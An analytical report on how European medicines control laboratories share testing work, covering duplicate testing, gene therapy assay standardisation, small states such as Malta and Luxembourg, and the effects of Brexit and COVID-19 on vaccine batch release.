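EMA selects products by risk, so the next 20 on the list should be less likely to have defects than the first 20. In the example, the second laboratory is the better use of capacity if the next 20 have less than 31% of the risk of the first 20. That is possible, but EMA's risk model would have to be very good at separating risky products from safe ones.

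A second laboratory's result also makes a failure easier to interpret. A regulator with one low potency result has to find out whether the vaccine or the test is at fault before it can recall anything. The vaccine is the more likely cause if both laboratories find low potency. If they disagree, the regulator still doesn't know which result is right, but it has learned early that the test needs attention.

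The third benefit is having a backup if one laboratory closes. The number of defects found doesn't measure this benefit, which may matter a good deal for a product that few laboratories can test.

A single laboratory can sometimes find a fault in the method itself. In 2025, Danish inspectors had doubts about a manufacturer and asked their laboratory to check two of its products. The analysts found that the instructions for one product specified too little solvent to dissolve all of the reference standard. The company had made the same mistake when it validated the method, and its quality control staff had already doubled the solvent without getting the change approved. The medicine itself met its specification.

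The network could also use two laboratories only for the most variable property, usually potency, and one for the rest. This would free some capacity for other products.

### Learning to test gene therapies together

Gene therapies carry a working gene into a patient's cells, often inside the shell of a harmless virus called adeno-associated virus (AAV). The network's gene therapy group has been developing methods for testing these therapies.

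EDQM's *Gene therapy* says the group aims to save time and resources by sharing knowledge and technologies. The group's 11 members meet once a year, and the Danish Medicines Agency hosted the 13th meeting in 2023. NIBSC's *Gene Therapy* describes the British institute as a member. At the network's 2021 annual meeting, members agreed to promote independent testing of gene therapies if there was enough investment in staff and equipment. The group had been meeting for about a decade by then, which suggests that shared knowledge alone does not create the capacity to test.

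The group began with two basic measurements. Doctors set the dose of an AAV medicine by the number of viral genomes, the pieces of DNA that carry the gene. Laboratories count these by quantitative PCR, which copies the DNA in cycles until there is enough to detect. Each cycle roughly doubles the DNA, so an error of one cycle doubles or halves the estimated dose. *Validation of a qPCR method for determination of viral genome titres* explains that a common method would make it easier to compare doses used in the clinic with later quality control results. In *OMCL Gene Therapy Working Group study published* (2023), EDQM called the study a promising step towards standard methods.

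The second measurement is the number of virus shells, including empty ones that carry no gene and so don't help the patient. The group ran a collaborative study to validate an ELISA for this measurement, and EDQM announced the outcome in December 2024. The test produces a colour, and the analyst converts its strength into a number of shells using a curve made with a reference material of known concentration. Two laboratories with different reference materials can therefore get different results even if both do the test perfectly.

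A laboratory validating a method alone can check whether it gets the same results on different days. A collaborative study can also measure the differences between laboratories. If each laboratory's results are consistent but differ from those of the others, the likely causes are equipment, reagents or different interpretations of the instructions. The group can then make the protocol more precise, which leaves much less for a laboratory that adopts it later to work out for itself.

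Dividing the number of genomes by the number of shells gives the proportion that are full, and errors in the two measurements can compound. Suppose a sample has 10 trillion shells, of which 8 trillion are full. If a laboratory counts 30% too many genomes and 30% too few shells, it will calculate that 149% of the shells are full.

The Cell and Gene Therapy Catapult, a British research organisation outside the network, also worked with the UK medicines regulator to study how far AAV measurements disagree. They sent AAV2, one type of the virus, to several British laboratories to see how the laboratories' methods varied. If competent laboratories disagree widely about the same material, a state cannot safely rely on measurements from foreign laboratories or from its own.

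McNulty (2025) reports on a study that compared several ways of measuring the proportion of full shells. Results from combining PCR and ELISA varied especially widely, partly because the laboratories obtained the two counts in different ways. Results from optical methods varied much less, with a standard deviation between laboratories of less than 10%. Spinning the shells at high speed to separate full from empty ones gave consistent results within a laboratory, but results varied by about 25% between laboratories when half the shells were full.

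These results suggest that the choice of method matters at least as much as the laboratory's skill. The industry already had fairly uniform procedures for the optical methods, which probably explains much of the agreement. *Standardisation in the Analytical Characterization of Adeno-Associated Virus (AAV) Vectors* (2026), a review, argues for well-characterised reference materials for the same reason.

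The control laboratories' two studies also used AAV2. Other types of the virus have different shells, so an antibody that catches AAV2 may not catch them. For example, Zolgensma, a gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy, uses AAV9, and laboratories would need other antibodies and reference materials to count its shells. Counting shells would still not show whether the gene works once it reaches a cell. Laboratories need a potency test for that, and they usually have to set one up separately for each product.

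## Countries with a broad laboratory, a small one or none

Denmark has its own broad medicines laboratory. Cyprus and Luxembourg test medicines inside larger public laboratories that also do many other kinds of work. Malta has no control laboratory and relies mainly on the United Kingdom.

| | Denmark | Cyprus | Luxembourg | Malta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Part of the medicines agency | Part of a general state laboratory | Part of the national health laboratory | None |
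| Staff | 32 full-time posts for medicines | Spread over 19 laboratories, most of them for other work | 415 people in all departments | No testing staff |
| What it tests | Chemical and biological medicines | Human and veterinary medicines | Tablets, among other products | Nothing |
| Work for other states | Cell-based tests, work on European standards | 16 testing operations for EMA, 1998–2017 | 17 testing operations for EMA in the same years, plus generics | Assessments and factory inspections, but no tests |
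| Work by other states | Six products sent abroad in 2025 | New vaccines | New vaccines | All laboratory tests |
| Who decides what to test | The agency, using a risk database | The laboratory, with the responsible authorities | The health authorities | The medicines authority |

### Denmark's broad laboratory

The Danish laboratory shares a building and several databases with the inspectors who visit factories and the assessors who review companies' applications. The Danish Medicines Agency considers this very important because an inspector with doubts about a product can discuss them with a chemist in the same building. The laboratory's target is 150 finished products a year, which it easily exceeded in 2024 and 2025.

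Some of the Danish laboratory's tests address questions that arise in Denmark. The Danish Medicines Agency's *Annual OMCL Report 2024* (2025) describes tests on nine batches of the potassium iodide tablets that the country stockpiles for emergencies. In 2024, a Facebook group of patients complained that their medicine looked different and no longer had the same effect. The laboratory tested nine samples from batches released in different years and found no difference between them. A foreign laboratory could have run these tests, but it would have had less reason to prioritise them over its own work.

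Denmark also does a lot of work for other states. In 2025 its biological team worked on four studies of centrally authorised medicines, two of them carried over from 2024, using methods that included cell-based potency tests. The team also helped check the European Pharmacopoeia's draft standard for adalimumab, an antibody against inflammatory diseases, by trying four methods on six products. Any laboratory that later tests adalimumab can use the standard.

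Under the arrangement for medicines authorised in several states, the laboratory sent 11 products to other control laboratories in 2024 and six in 2025. It asks for an extra pack of each product so its own staff can check the label while the foreign laboratory runs the tests. This makes sense because a chemist in Lisbon can measure the active ingredient but probably can't judge a Danish leaflet.

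### What a year without failures means

The laboratory found no failures among the authorised medicines it analysed in 2025 and very few in 2024. These figures are weak evidence that Denmark could do without the tests.

The laboratory analysed fewer than the 229 products it called in, because it checked only the labels or documents of some. In the network's scheme for medicines authorised in several states, 3.4% of projects in 2023 had a result outside the specification. If Denmark analysed 50 products with that failure rate, it would have an 18% chance of finding no failures. With 100 products, the chance would be 3%. Both figures are probably too low, because related products tend to pass or fail together. For example, the 29 products the laboratory requested that contain the cancer drug lenalidomide came from only six companies.

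A year with no failed tests could mean that manufacturers are careful, that the prospect of a test makes them careful, or that the laboratory is testing the wrong things. Annual totals don't show which explanation is right.

Running a company's method can also uncover problems even when the medicine passes. In 2025 the laboratory tested two products from a company that had bought many medicines from other firms. Both met their specifications, but the analysts had difficulty with one of the methods. The documents showed that the company had changed this method and others while transferring them, without the agency's approval. The company now has to correct its file and study how small changes in conditions affect its method.

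Still, most of Denmark's objections concern labels and documents, which staff can check without a laboratory. Between 2023 and 2024, for instance, Denmark examined the seals on 213 products and found that about 10% of the seals did not work, typically because a sticker came off without leaving a trace. A state with no laboratory could copy this part of the Danish programme with a few trained people and a supply of packs.

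### The loss of the radiopharmaceutical team

Denmark found many more failures in radiopharmaceuticals, the class it has stopped testing. Over the three years to 2024, 15% of its controls of these medicines had a result outside the specification, 46% found errors in the documentation, and 8% found errors that could affect the medicine's stability. It chose some products because they seemed risky, so the rates for the whole market are probably lower.

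The team had three chemists and two technicians. It was the only such team in the network, so it sometimes tested products at the request of other laboratories. It shared the details of all its radiopharmaceutical controls with the network, however the product had been authorised.

In August 2024 the laboratory learned that the Danish government would cut 1,000 full-time posts across the ministries in 2025. The agency ended radiopharmaceutical testing as a result, and the laboratory's headcount fell from 39 to 34. Other states had a little over four months to find a replacement, and the team had to spend much of 2024 closing down the testing.

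Five posts were 0.5% of the government's target. Twenty states could have covered the team's salaries by each paying for a quarter of a post. Instead, Denmark would have had to pay for a service that mostly benefited other countries, and it had little reason to protect that service in a round of cuts. Olson and Zeckhauser described this free-riding problem. The affected states apparently had no contract obliging Denmark to continue.

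The Danish laboratory has completed the closure, which leaves a new gap in the network. Denmark can still review companies' documents and labels and send a specialist on inspections of the hospitals and factories that make radiopharmaceuticals. In its report on 2025, the laboratory wrote "Nothing to report" under difficulties. Its plans for 2026 include ear preparations, antibiotics and medicines approved long ago.

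### Cyprus and Luxembourg

Cyprus, which has less than a fifth of Denmark's population, tests medicines at its State General Laboratory, which also tests food and consumer goods. The laboratory's annual report for 2022 dates this arrangement to 1932, when the laboratory was founded with medicines and food among its first priorities. In 2022 five of its specialised laboratories tested consumer products, including human and veterinary medicines, cosmetics, children's toys, household chemicals, thermal paper and leather.

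The State General Laboratory has 19 laboratories, which share a quality assurance unit, an IT unit, three other units, stores and accounts. This reduces the fixed cost of testing medicines. If a separate medicines laboratory had six analysts and needed two more people for accreditation, purchasing and maintenance, a quarter of its staff would be doing support work. In a general laboratory, support staff can serve many more analysts, and the same mass spectrometer can be used to look for pesticides in food and undeclared drugs in supplements.

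The savings are smaller for biological medicines, because testing food and toys gives a laboratory little reason to keep the cell cultures that many vaccine tests require. Neither Cyprus nor Luxembourg was among the 12 countries whose laboratories offered COVID-19 vaccine tests in October 2020, but both could use batch certificates from elsewhere. A general laboratory also has to decide whether to test medicines or food first when an instrument is busy, a less obvious problem in a medicines agency.

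Luxembourg has a similar arrangement. Its Laboratoire national de santé (LNS) is a public health laboratory whose departments also cover microbiology and forensic medicine. It had 415 staff at the end of 2025, according to Chronicle.lu's *LNS Reports EUR2.74 Million Profit, Highlights Six Flagship Projects*. Only some of them can be working on medicines, so this total is not comparable with Denmark's 32 posts. The laboratory's part in EMA's clopidogrel campaign shows that a small country can contribute useful work on ordinary chemical medicines.

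### What Luxembourg's planned agency would change

Luxembourg has no separate medicines agency, so its health directorate supervises medicines along with its other duties. A bill before parliament would create such an agency. Its drafters warn that the directorate has too few people to monitor, control and evaluate medicines and health products, which could put public health at risk.

The project has moved slowly. The Luxembourg government approved an earlier bill in December 2019, filed it in February 2020 and amended it twice in 2023. The Council of State, which advises on legislation, gave its opinion in March 2024. The government then withdrew the bill, according to its *Exposé des motifs*, the explanatory note to the present bill. The replacement was still a bill on 28 August 2026, the date of an opinion in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant création d’un établissement public*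 (2026).

The agency would supervise medicines and health products from manufacture to distribution and storage. The October 2025 amendments in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2025) would also transfer the licensing of companies that make or import medicines from the minister to the agency. Its inspectors could photograph premises and equipment, and a scientific committee would help it keep up with research abroad.

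These powers would mainly help Luxembourg choose what to test and act on the results. More inspectors and assessors might choose samples better, but they would not increase the number the LNS can analyse. If testing stays at the LNS, the people who choose the products and the people who test them will work for different institutions, so the two groups would have to arrange the contact that Danish inspectors and chemists get from sharing a building.

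Hiring may be harder than drafting the law. In amendments of July 2026, the government proposed public-service status for the agency's managers and staff, to make the agency stable and independent. The text allows private-law contracts only as an exception, for highly specific expertise (Chambre des Députés, 2026). An agency of this size may need that exception quite often, because it will have few people in each speciality and will find it difficult to replace anyone who leaves.

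### Malta and its British laboratory

Malta is similar in size to Luxembourg but buys its testing abroad. According to the Malta Medicines Authority's *Annual Report 2023*, the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, arranges for a control laboratory to test samples for Malta. In 2023 the authority sampled four products from the local market under its national plan and two more under a European plan that EDQM coordinates.

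The Maltese authority decides what to test, takes the samples and acts on the results, and only the analysis takes place abroad. This roughly matches the advice in the Pan American Health Organization's *Toolkit for the Establishment of a Medical Products Regulatory System* (2025), which recommends that small states concentrate on the functions no other authority can perform for them. The toolkit counts market surveillance among these, but a state can run its own surveillance without owning the testing instruments. *Addressing the challenges of regulatory systems strengthening in small states* (Preston, Freitas Dias and colleagues, 2020) also discusses relying on other regulators and pooling work within a region.

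Malta needs local staff to work out which warnings about medicines matter there, because a foreign laboratory could not do so. In 2023 its inspectorate received 519 alerts about defective medicines and reports of factories that broke manufacturing rules. After investigating, it recalled five products from the Maltese market.

A state without a laboratory, such as Malta, has no testing to trade, but it can provide assessments and inspections that other states use. In 2023 Malta completed 50 procedures in which it led the assessment of a medicine for several states, and its inspectors visited 24 factories outside the EU. It appears to be good at this work, since its licensing director reported difficulty keeping up with requests to lead assessments.

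EMA's 20-year record also lists no laboratory for Iceland or Liechtenstein. Iceland's inspectors still took samples of centrally authorised medicines, which laboratories elsewhere tested at EMA's expense, so Iceland did not need its own contract for that work. Liechtenstein, with about 40,000 people, relies heavily on Switzerland and Austria to regulate medicines. Either country could look up other states' results for medicines authorised in several states. But a suspicious product sold only in Iceland would not be in anyone else's testing plan, and Iceland would have to find a laboratory willing to test it.

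### The case for a Maltese laboratory

Malta has considered building its own laboratory for some years. In *Setting up an official medicines control laboratory*, a master's dissertation at the University of Malta, Mina (2022) argues that it should. Mina prepared a questionnaire on equipment, skills, staff and finances, which EDQM sent to 71 control laboratories, and also drew on the Malta Medicines Authority's assessment of needs, costs and benefits. Mina concludes that a laboratory would be feasible and would make testing cheaper and faster.

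The argument about time is a good one, because a small island may receive only a few shipments of a medicine each year. If a patient complains about a batch and the sample waits in a queue abroad, pharmacies could sell the rest of the batch before the result arrives. Malta's inspectors, who carried out 17 inspections of local manufacturers and importers in 2023, could also benefit from having a chemist nearby, as Denmark's inspectors do.

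Mina also expects the laboratory to attract work that now goes abroad. Private companies in Malta use foreign laboratories too, and control laboratories can test cosmetics, food supplements, medical devices and tattoo inks as well as medicines. More customers would spread the fixed costs. In the dissertation, Mina cites the batch release of COVID-19 vaccines as an opportunity that Malta missed.

There is also a strategic argument for a laboratory in Malta. The country depends on a regulator in the UK, which has left the EU, and the Danish closure shows that a foreign laboratory can stop a service for domestic reasons. Analysts in Malta would help the authority interpret results even when the tests were done elsewhere.

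*Feasibility of an official medicines control laboratory*, a doctoral dissertation by Gatt Baldacchino (2023), looks more closely at the obstacles. Gatt Baldacchino visited control laboratories abroad and manufacturers' laboratories in Malta, held a focus group, and surveyed Malta's public testing laboratories. The survey found shortages of expertise, technical staff and money, as well as problems with accreditation. Gatt Baldacchino proposes that the new laboratory test for other public laboratories, in Malta and abroad, and train their staff. This would make fuller use of the new laboratory's own people and equipment.

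### The cost of staying competent

A small country may test too few medicines to keep a laboratory busy. Malta selected four products under its national plan in 2023. Denmark checked about seven finished products for each full-time post in 2025, and at that rate four products would occupy one person for about seven months. The comparison is rough, because Danish staff also do much other work and some of their checks cover only paperwork. But a laboratory needs more than one person, if only so that somebody can review the results and cover for illness.

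EMA's rates suggest the price of buying tests instead. The Czech laboratory could receive €2,900 to €4,600 for each chemical medicine, so testing four at those rates would cost €11,600 to €18,400. The MHRA may charge Malta more, since EMA's fee does not have to cover a laboratory's full costs.

Suppose a Maltese laboratory employed five people at €40,000 each, an invented figure. The €200,000 spent on their salaries would instead pay for tests of 69 chemical medicines at EMA's basic rate, or 34 at twice that rate. Malta would also have to pay for the laboratory's instruments, reference materials and premises. If Malta's main worry is that it tests too few products, it could test many more by spending the same money abroad.

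Testing four products a year would also give analysts very little practice, because each product may need a different method, which the laboratory would run only once. Proficiency tests help to maintain skills, but they take time. Denmark's laboratory took part in more proficiency tests in 2025 than there were products in Malta's national plan for 2023.

A local laboratory would save less time than one might expect from the shorter distance. It could immediately start a test it already ran, such as a screen for undeclared drugs. For an unfamiliar medicine, it would have to obtain the company's method and reference material and get the method working, which could take longer than sending the sample to a laboratory that has used the method before. A contract with a deadline, like those in EMA's programme, might reduce delays more than a local laboratory would.

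COVID-19 vaccines are an unconvincing example of an opportunity Malta missed by having no laboratory. A new laboratory there would have needed a long method transfer and staff experienced in PCR and cell culture. Even Bulgaria's established laboratory offered few of the methods in EDQM's 2020 survey. Companies choose where to send their batches and would have had little reason to choose a laboratory with no record in vaccines.

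Testing for private companies would bring in more samples but could threaten the laboratory's independence, because much of its income might come from manufacturers whose products it also checked for the state. Testing for other governments would avoid that problem, but they can already choose from established laboratories.

MaltaToday's *Public Health Laboratory without accreditation since 2021* reports that Malta's national food laboratory lost its accreditation because of structural defects in its building. The laboratory continued to test, and European Commission auditors accepted that its quality system followed the international standard, but the loss still hampered official food controls. Recognition within the medicines network depends on the same standard, so other states might not rely on the work of a new medicines laboratory with similar trouble.

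Staff may be the scarcest resource. Malta's public laboratories already struggle to find technical experts, and the medicines authority needs scientists for assessments that other states are asking it to lead. A chemist might contribute less to Malta and to Europe by testing a few tablets in a new laboratory than by assessing applications.

For Malta, a small medicines unit inside the public health laboratory seems more realistic than a separate institution. The food laboratory already has a chemistry section, and in 2024 the government promised a plan to move it to better premises. The unit could share the laboratory's support staff, as in Cyprus, and concentrate on suspicious products, supplements and simple tablets. Other small states have plenty of such products. Ireland's regulator, the HPRA, detained 1,000,984 dosage units of falsified and other illegal medicines in 2024, according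 to its *Annual Report 2024*. Malta would continue to send biological medicines abroad for testing, preferably with a second laboratory available.

This would meet Mina's best arguments, which are about speed and local judgement, at a much lower fixed cost. It would work only if the food laboratory first regained its accreditation. The Malta Medicines Authority was still studying the feasibility of a control laboratory in 2023.

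### Dividing the work inside a country

Large states also divide medicines testing, but they don't need a treaty to do so. Belgium's public health institute, Sciensano, has one service for medicines and health products, where the work is mainly chemical, and another for vaccines and blood products. A single management can move money between the two services or decide which should buy an instrument.

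Germany divides the work between levels of government. The Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, a federal body, tests vaccines and other biomedicines, while the states supervise the market in ordinary medicines and have laboratories to test them. Several northern states share a laboratory in Bremen. The state of Bremen has roughly 700,000 people, about as many as Luxembourg, and would face many of the same costs if it tested everything alone. Sharing is easier for German states than for Malta, because the states have the same federal medicines law and don't need to send samples across a national border.

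The UK's regulator tests biological medicines in its own laboratories and contracts out chemical testing to LGC, a private company that was the government's chemistry laboratory until 1996. The regulator can set deadlines and prices in the contract and does not have to maintain every instrument itself. But the contractor then has most of the practical skill, and a new contractor would have to learn the work. The contract also has to protect official testing from any commercial interest the company has in the manufacturers.

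The British arrangement also matters to Malta. If Malta sends the MHRA a tablet, the MHRA may pass it on to LGC, and the result would then depend on a contract that Malta is not party to. Malta should therefore ask which laboratory will do the work and how much notice it would get if that laboratory changed.

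## How the division changed after Brexit and during COVID-19

The UK regulator that arranges Malta's tests also runs the National Institute for Biological Standards and Control (NIBSC), which used to release vaccines and blood products for the whole EU. NIBSC's certificates stopped being valid in the EU at the end of 2020, just as the network was starting to release COVID-19 vaccines. The two events overlapped, so their effects are hard to separate, but they are still the best evidence available on what happens when a large laboratory leaves the network or demand suddenly rises.

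### Manufacturers left before the law changed

NIBSC issued 4,466 batch release certificates in the year to March 2019, according to *NIBSC Highlights from 2018/19* (Donatantonio, 2019), a paper for the regulator's board. Keitel reports in *Independent control contributes to ensuring vaccine quality* that laboratories in 12 member states tested just over 4,000 batches of vaccine in 2018. NIBSC's share can't be calculated from these figures, because NIBSC's total seems to include blood products and plasma pools.

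Companies were already taking their work elsewhere. The number of vaccine and blood product batches at NIBSC had fallen by 46% since 2017, and its income had fallen too. The UK was due to leave the EU on 29 March 2019. *UK Offers No-Deal Brexit Guidance for Biologics Manufacturers* (Brennan, 2019) describes no-deal guidance with the same cut-off date. GMP Compliance's *Brexit* quotes EMA's advice from that February, which gave companies a strong reason to move early because the EU would stop recognising NIBSC's certificates on the day of withdrawal, even for batches already certified. An EU laboratory could take the British certificate into account, but it would have to issue its own.

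NIBSC tested 40% more plasma pools in March 2019 than a year earlier, and then the number dropped sharply. Companies presumably wanted their certificates before the Brexit deadline.

The deadline then moved, and NIBSC promised manufacturers "business as usual" in the meantime in its *Update on Official Control Authority Batch Release (OCABR) testing*. But a company that had already transferred its methods to another laboratory had little reason to come back. In 2020, the last year of recognition, the UK released only 3% of Europe's vaccine batches, according to *La libération des lots de vaccins et de médicaments dérivés du sang* (2021), part of the annual report of the French medicines agency, ANSM.

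The 3% understates what the network lost, because much of the work had already left the UK. If the European total was steady and the UK's testing of vaccines fell as fast as its testing of blood products, the UK's share in 2017 was at least 5% or 6%. It was higher if companies kept leaving after March 2019.

Laboratories also depended on NIBSC in ways that batch counts do not measure. It ran a yearly workshop where staff from other control laboratories learned to use genetically modified mice to check that the virus in polio vaccine does not damage the nervous system. It also supplied influenza reagents, a job that did not depend on EU membership. Donatantonio does not break the certificates down by product, so it is unclear for which classes of vaccine or blood product laboratories relied on NIBSC most.

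### Who took over

ANSM also published each country's share of European vaccine batch release for the following two years in *La libération des lots de vaccins et de médicaments dérivés du sang* (2022) and ANSM (2023).

| Country | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 35.4% | 27.3% | 26.7% |
| Belgium | 23.4% | 23.9% | 29.7% |
| Netherlands | 13.9% | 16% | 11.3% |
| Germany | 12.3% | 17.6% | 17.3% |
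| Austria | 6.6% | 11.4% | 10.6% |
| United Kingdom | 3% | none | none |
| All others | 5.4% | about 4% | about 4.5% |

Germany and Austria each gained about five percentage points in 2021, but Brexit does not explain these gains. That year the laboratories released more than 1,600 batches of COVID-19 vaccine and about 3,600 of other vaccines. The UK still had only about 110 batches to give up (three per cent of 3,600), and the pandemic added roughly 15 times that number.

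Most of the move happened earlier, and the French figures for those years show no lasting increase. ANSM certified 1,518 vaccine batches in 2017, 1,714 in 2018 and 1,589 in 2019. Manufacturers chose the new laboratories, but nobody appears to have published a list of their choices or how long each method transfer took.

Companies had four and a half years between the referendum of June 2016 and the end of recognition, enough for three 18-month transfers in a row. COVID-19 vaccines were the exception, because they did not exist when companies were making their plans. In its October 2020 list of laboratories, published 11 weeks before the transition period ended, EDQM strongly advised manufacturers always to include one from a remaining member state, in case British certificates lost their validity after that period. A company that had prepared only with NIBSC would have needed a very fast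 transfer.

### The UK on its own

From 1 January 2021, companies had to send samples and records to NIBSC for nearly every batch they wanted to sell in Great Britain, including batches that an EU laboratory had already passed. The main exceptions were batches made and certified in Switzerland or Israel, with which the UK has its own agreements.

Northern Ireland continued to accept EU certificates, but with a restriction on vaccines. A vaccine made and certified in Belgium could go straight to Belfast, but if it was made in Belgium and certified in Germany, the company needed a NIBSC certificate or a waiver. NIBSC expected to grant waivers for most existing vaccines.

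The UK kept some access to other laboratories' results after Brexit. For a limited period, NIBSC considered a batch's EU certificate when deciding whether to test the batch or only review its documents. On 21 January 2021 it became an observer in the batch release network, which restored the exchange of information after a three-week gap. EDQM's *New status of NIBSC (UK) as observer within OCABR network post-Brexit* (2021) says that observer status did not include recognition of certificates, which would require a formal agreement between the EU and the UK. NIBSC remains an observer and still belongs to the wider network of control laboratories. It also offers to test batches for the EU market as a subcontractor to an EU laboratory.

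The extra certificate adds little delay. NIBSC took 3.9 days on average in 2019 and 2020, according to its *Guidance for manufacturers of biological medicines*. For COVID-19 vaccines tested in parallel with the manufacturer, it typically added one or two days.

Duplicated work is probably the greater problem. NIBSC could leave a vaccine to Germany or Belgium when it was in the network, but now it has to set up tests for almost every vaccine the UK uses, even if the UK needs only a few batches. By February 2022 it had tested a little over 210 batches of COVID-19 vaccine, two of which failed to meet the specification in one test, according to the *Freedom of Information request on first batch of COVID-19 vaccine (FOI 22/022)* (2022). EU laboratories had handled more than 2,750 by July 2022. The MHRA later put the British total at over 360.

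The loss of EU work also reduced the regulator's income. PoliticsHome (2024) reports that the UK government gave the MHRA £12.8 million to make up for revenue lost after Brexit. Reports in late 2021 said that as many as 300 staff could lose their jobs. Both figures are for the whole regulator, so the effect of losing batch release alone cannot be worked out from them.

The UK managed on its own because NIBSC could already test a wide range of products. *National control laboratory independent lot testing of COVID-19 vaccines* (Rose, Stickings and colleagues, 2021) traces independent testing in Britain to a 1925 law and credits decades of experience for how quickly NIBSC set up the new tests. Bulgaria could not have done the same if it had left the network. The British case is therefore weak evidence of how a state whose laboratory tests a narrow range of products would manage alone.

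### COVID-19 vaccines

The laboratories had their first COVID-19 certificates ready almost as soon as the manufacturers submitted their records. The dates below come from *Independent control of COVID-19 vaccines by EU Official Control Authority Batch Release*.

| Vaccine | EU authorisation | Laboratory receives the records | First certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioNTech/Pfizer | 21 December 2020 | 21 December 2020 | 22 December 2020 |
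| Moderna | 6 January 2021 | 6 January 2021 | 6 January 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | 29 January 2021 | 1 February 2021 | 1 February 2021 |
| Janssen | 11 March 2021 | 8 April 2021 | 9 April 2021 |
| Novavax | 20 December 2021 | 20 February 2022 | 21 February 2022 |
| Valneva | 24 June 2022 | 12 August 2022 | 16 August 2022 |

The longest wait for a laboratory was four days. For the last three vaccines, between four and nine weeks passed before the company sent its records, so the laboratory was not what held up the first batch. (Sediri-Schön and colleagues date the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut's first release to 23 December 2020, a day later than the table.)

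The laboratories achieved this by preparing before anyone knew which vaccines would succeed. EDQM began organising them in March 2020. In November, before the EU had authorised any COVID-19 vaccine, it published three guidelines listing the tests. The laboratories took over a company's test method as soon as the company had shown that it worked in principle, without waiting for full validation. Before approval, they also tested batches against the specification they expected. Preparation took a few months instead of the usual 12 to 18, and in one case only four weeks.

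If a laboratory had started a transfer on the day of the first authorisation, even a four-week transfer would have delayed the first certificate from 22 December to the second half of January. A 12-month transfer would have delayed it until December 2021, unless Europe had gone without the independent test.

Early preparation was expensive and risky because laboratories bought equipment for vaccines that might never reach the market. Manufacturers were still changing their methods, and some specifications changed only hours before authorisation. Some companies new to Europe were also very reluctant to share information. For these reasons, Milne and her co-authors want companies to finish validation first in normal times.

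The choice of tests also saved time because none of them used animals. An animal test usually takes around 60 days, while the laboratory alternatives take between a few hours and a week.

The laboratories rejected a small number of batches. In one early case, a laboratory found that potency varied between vials of the same batch and that some were below specification. Regulators had part of the batch rejected, and the manufacturer improved its own test.

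### Five laboratories did nearly all the work

Eleven laboratories released vaccines of all kinds in 2021, but those in France, Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Austria handled 96% of the batches. They had already handled 92% in 2020, so the pandemic did not create this concentration. France's share fell in 2021 because the European total grew faster than the number of vaccine batches ANSM certified, which rose from 1,668 to 1,745.

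It is harder to find out which laboratory tested which COVID-19 vaccine, because Milne and her co-authors give each laboratory's total for 2021 but identify the laboratories only by letter. The Paul-Ehrlich-Institut tested mRNA and adenovirus vaccines, and ANSM also released some COVID-19 vaccines. Belgium's laboratory, Sciensano, released so many COVID-19 vaccines in 2022 that Belgium overtook France as Europe's largest releaser of vaccines. A certificate signed by Sciensano (2022) covers six-dose vials, the size Pfizer used, so Sciensano probably tested Pfizer's vaccine.

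Even countries with the largest laboratories rely heavily on laboratories elsewhere. In 2022, France released only 17% of the vaccine batches on its own market, while Belgium released 37% of them and Austria 19%. The French government would have a lot to lose if it held back certificates from its neighbours and they did the same.

In 2021, COVID-19 vaccines added about 44% to the 3,600 batches of other vaccines. Laboratories coped by working seven days a week, hiring staff where they could and postponing less essential work. According to EDQM, they kept up regular batch release and market surveillance. There were fewer batches of other vaccines than in 2018, when there were 4,000 or more, but the 2018 figure probably includes British batches. Milne and her co-authors say the pandemic did not affect the number of other vaccine batches.

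More than half of the COVID-19 batches the laboratories tested went outside the European Economic Area, to over 160 countries. The laboratories usually did not know where a batch would end up, which made it difficult for a state to have batches for its own patients tested first. It could still have held back the vaccine itself later.

### Whether a second laboratory protected supply

The Paul-Ehrlich-Institut says at least two laboratories had to be able to test each COVID-19 vaccine, in case testing failed at one of them. The network also planned for a laboratory dropping out but never had to use the plan, so the pandemic is weak evidence that a second laboratory can take over all the work when the first stops. The pandemic did provide good evidence that a second laboratory helps with a heavy workload and makes it more likely that one will be ready on time.

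The pandemic also threatened both laboratories at once, and in the earlier calculation a backup is worth less when both laboratories can fail together. Plates, pipette tips and cell growth medium were in short supply everywhere, so some laboratories had to find other suppliers, and staff at any laboratory could fall ill. The Paul-Ehrlich-Institut introduced shifts so that one infection would not send the whole testing team into quarantine. Such measures within each laboratory may have done as much to keep testing going as the second laboratory did.

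Brexit is a more direct test, because NIBSC lost its EU role. A company that already used both NIBSC and an EU laboratory could send all its EU batches to the EU laboratory, whereas a company that used only NIBSC needed a method transfer. Having a second laboratory was an obvious advantage, but measuring it would require comparing products with and without one, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison. In a small sign of strain, about 2% of the vaccine batches on the French market in 2020 were influenza vaccine imported from Britain without an EU certificate, which ANSM links to Brexit.

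Companies and laboratories have continued to share products since then. In 2023 ANSM set up three tests for Abrysvo, a new respiratory syncytial virus vaccine that it releases together with Sciensano. The tests identify the vaccine's two proteins, measure how much protein it contains by ELISA, and check its purity by chromatography (ANSM, 2024).

### How exposed the network is

Neither Brexit nor COVID-19 caused the network to lose a major centre suddenly. The UK had done 3% of the testing, so when it left, the remaining laboratories needed to do only about 3% more. If France had dropped out in 2021, the others would have had to do 38% more when they were already working weekends, and they would first have had to learn any French methods they lacked.

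Some of those methods are for pneumococcal vaccines, a growing specialism at ANSM. It already released Prevenar 13, Pfizer's vaccine against 13 strains of pneumococcus, which causes pneumonia and meningitis. It certified 278 finished batches for the European market in 2021. When Pfizer developed a version with seven more strains, it asked ANSM to release that too, and ANSM also took on a 15-strain vaccine from Merck. This was efficient because the analysts already knew the techniques. But another laboratory that wanted to take over would have to set up tests for every strain, and each new version adds to that work.

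The risk to a state that relies on a specialist laboratory depends less on the laboratory's size than on how much notice it gives before it stops and whether another laboratory has the skill. The closure of Denmark's radiopharmaceutical team shows this risk better than Brexit does. The team was far smaller than NIBSC, but other states had only about four months' notice, and no other laboratory in the network did the work. After Brexit, companies had years to move and several capable laboratories to choose from.

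### More capacity for cell-based tests

The network expected to run short of capacity for cell-based potency tests. At its annual meeting in September 2021, members discussed the rising cost and complexity of testing, and EDQM's account of the meeting says an increase in capacity for these tests "will become necessary", without giving a target, date or budget. Brexit had just reduced this capacity slightly, because NIBSC was one of the seven laboratories that had offered a potency test by flow cytometry in the 2020 survey.

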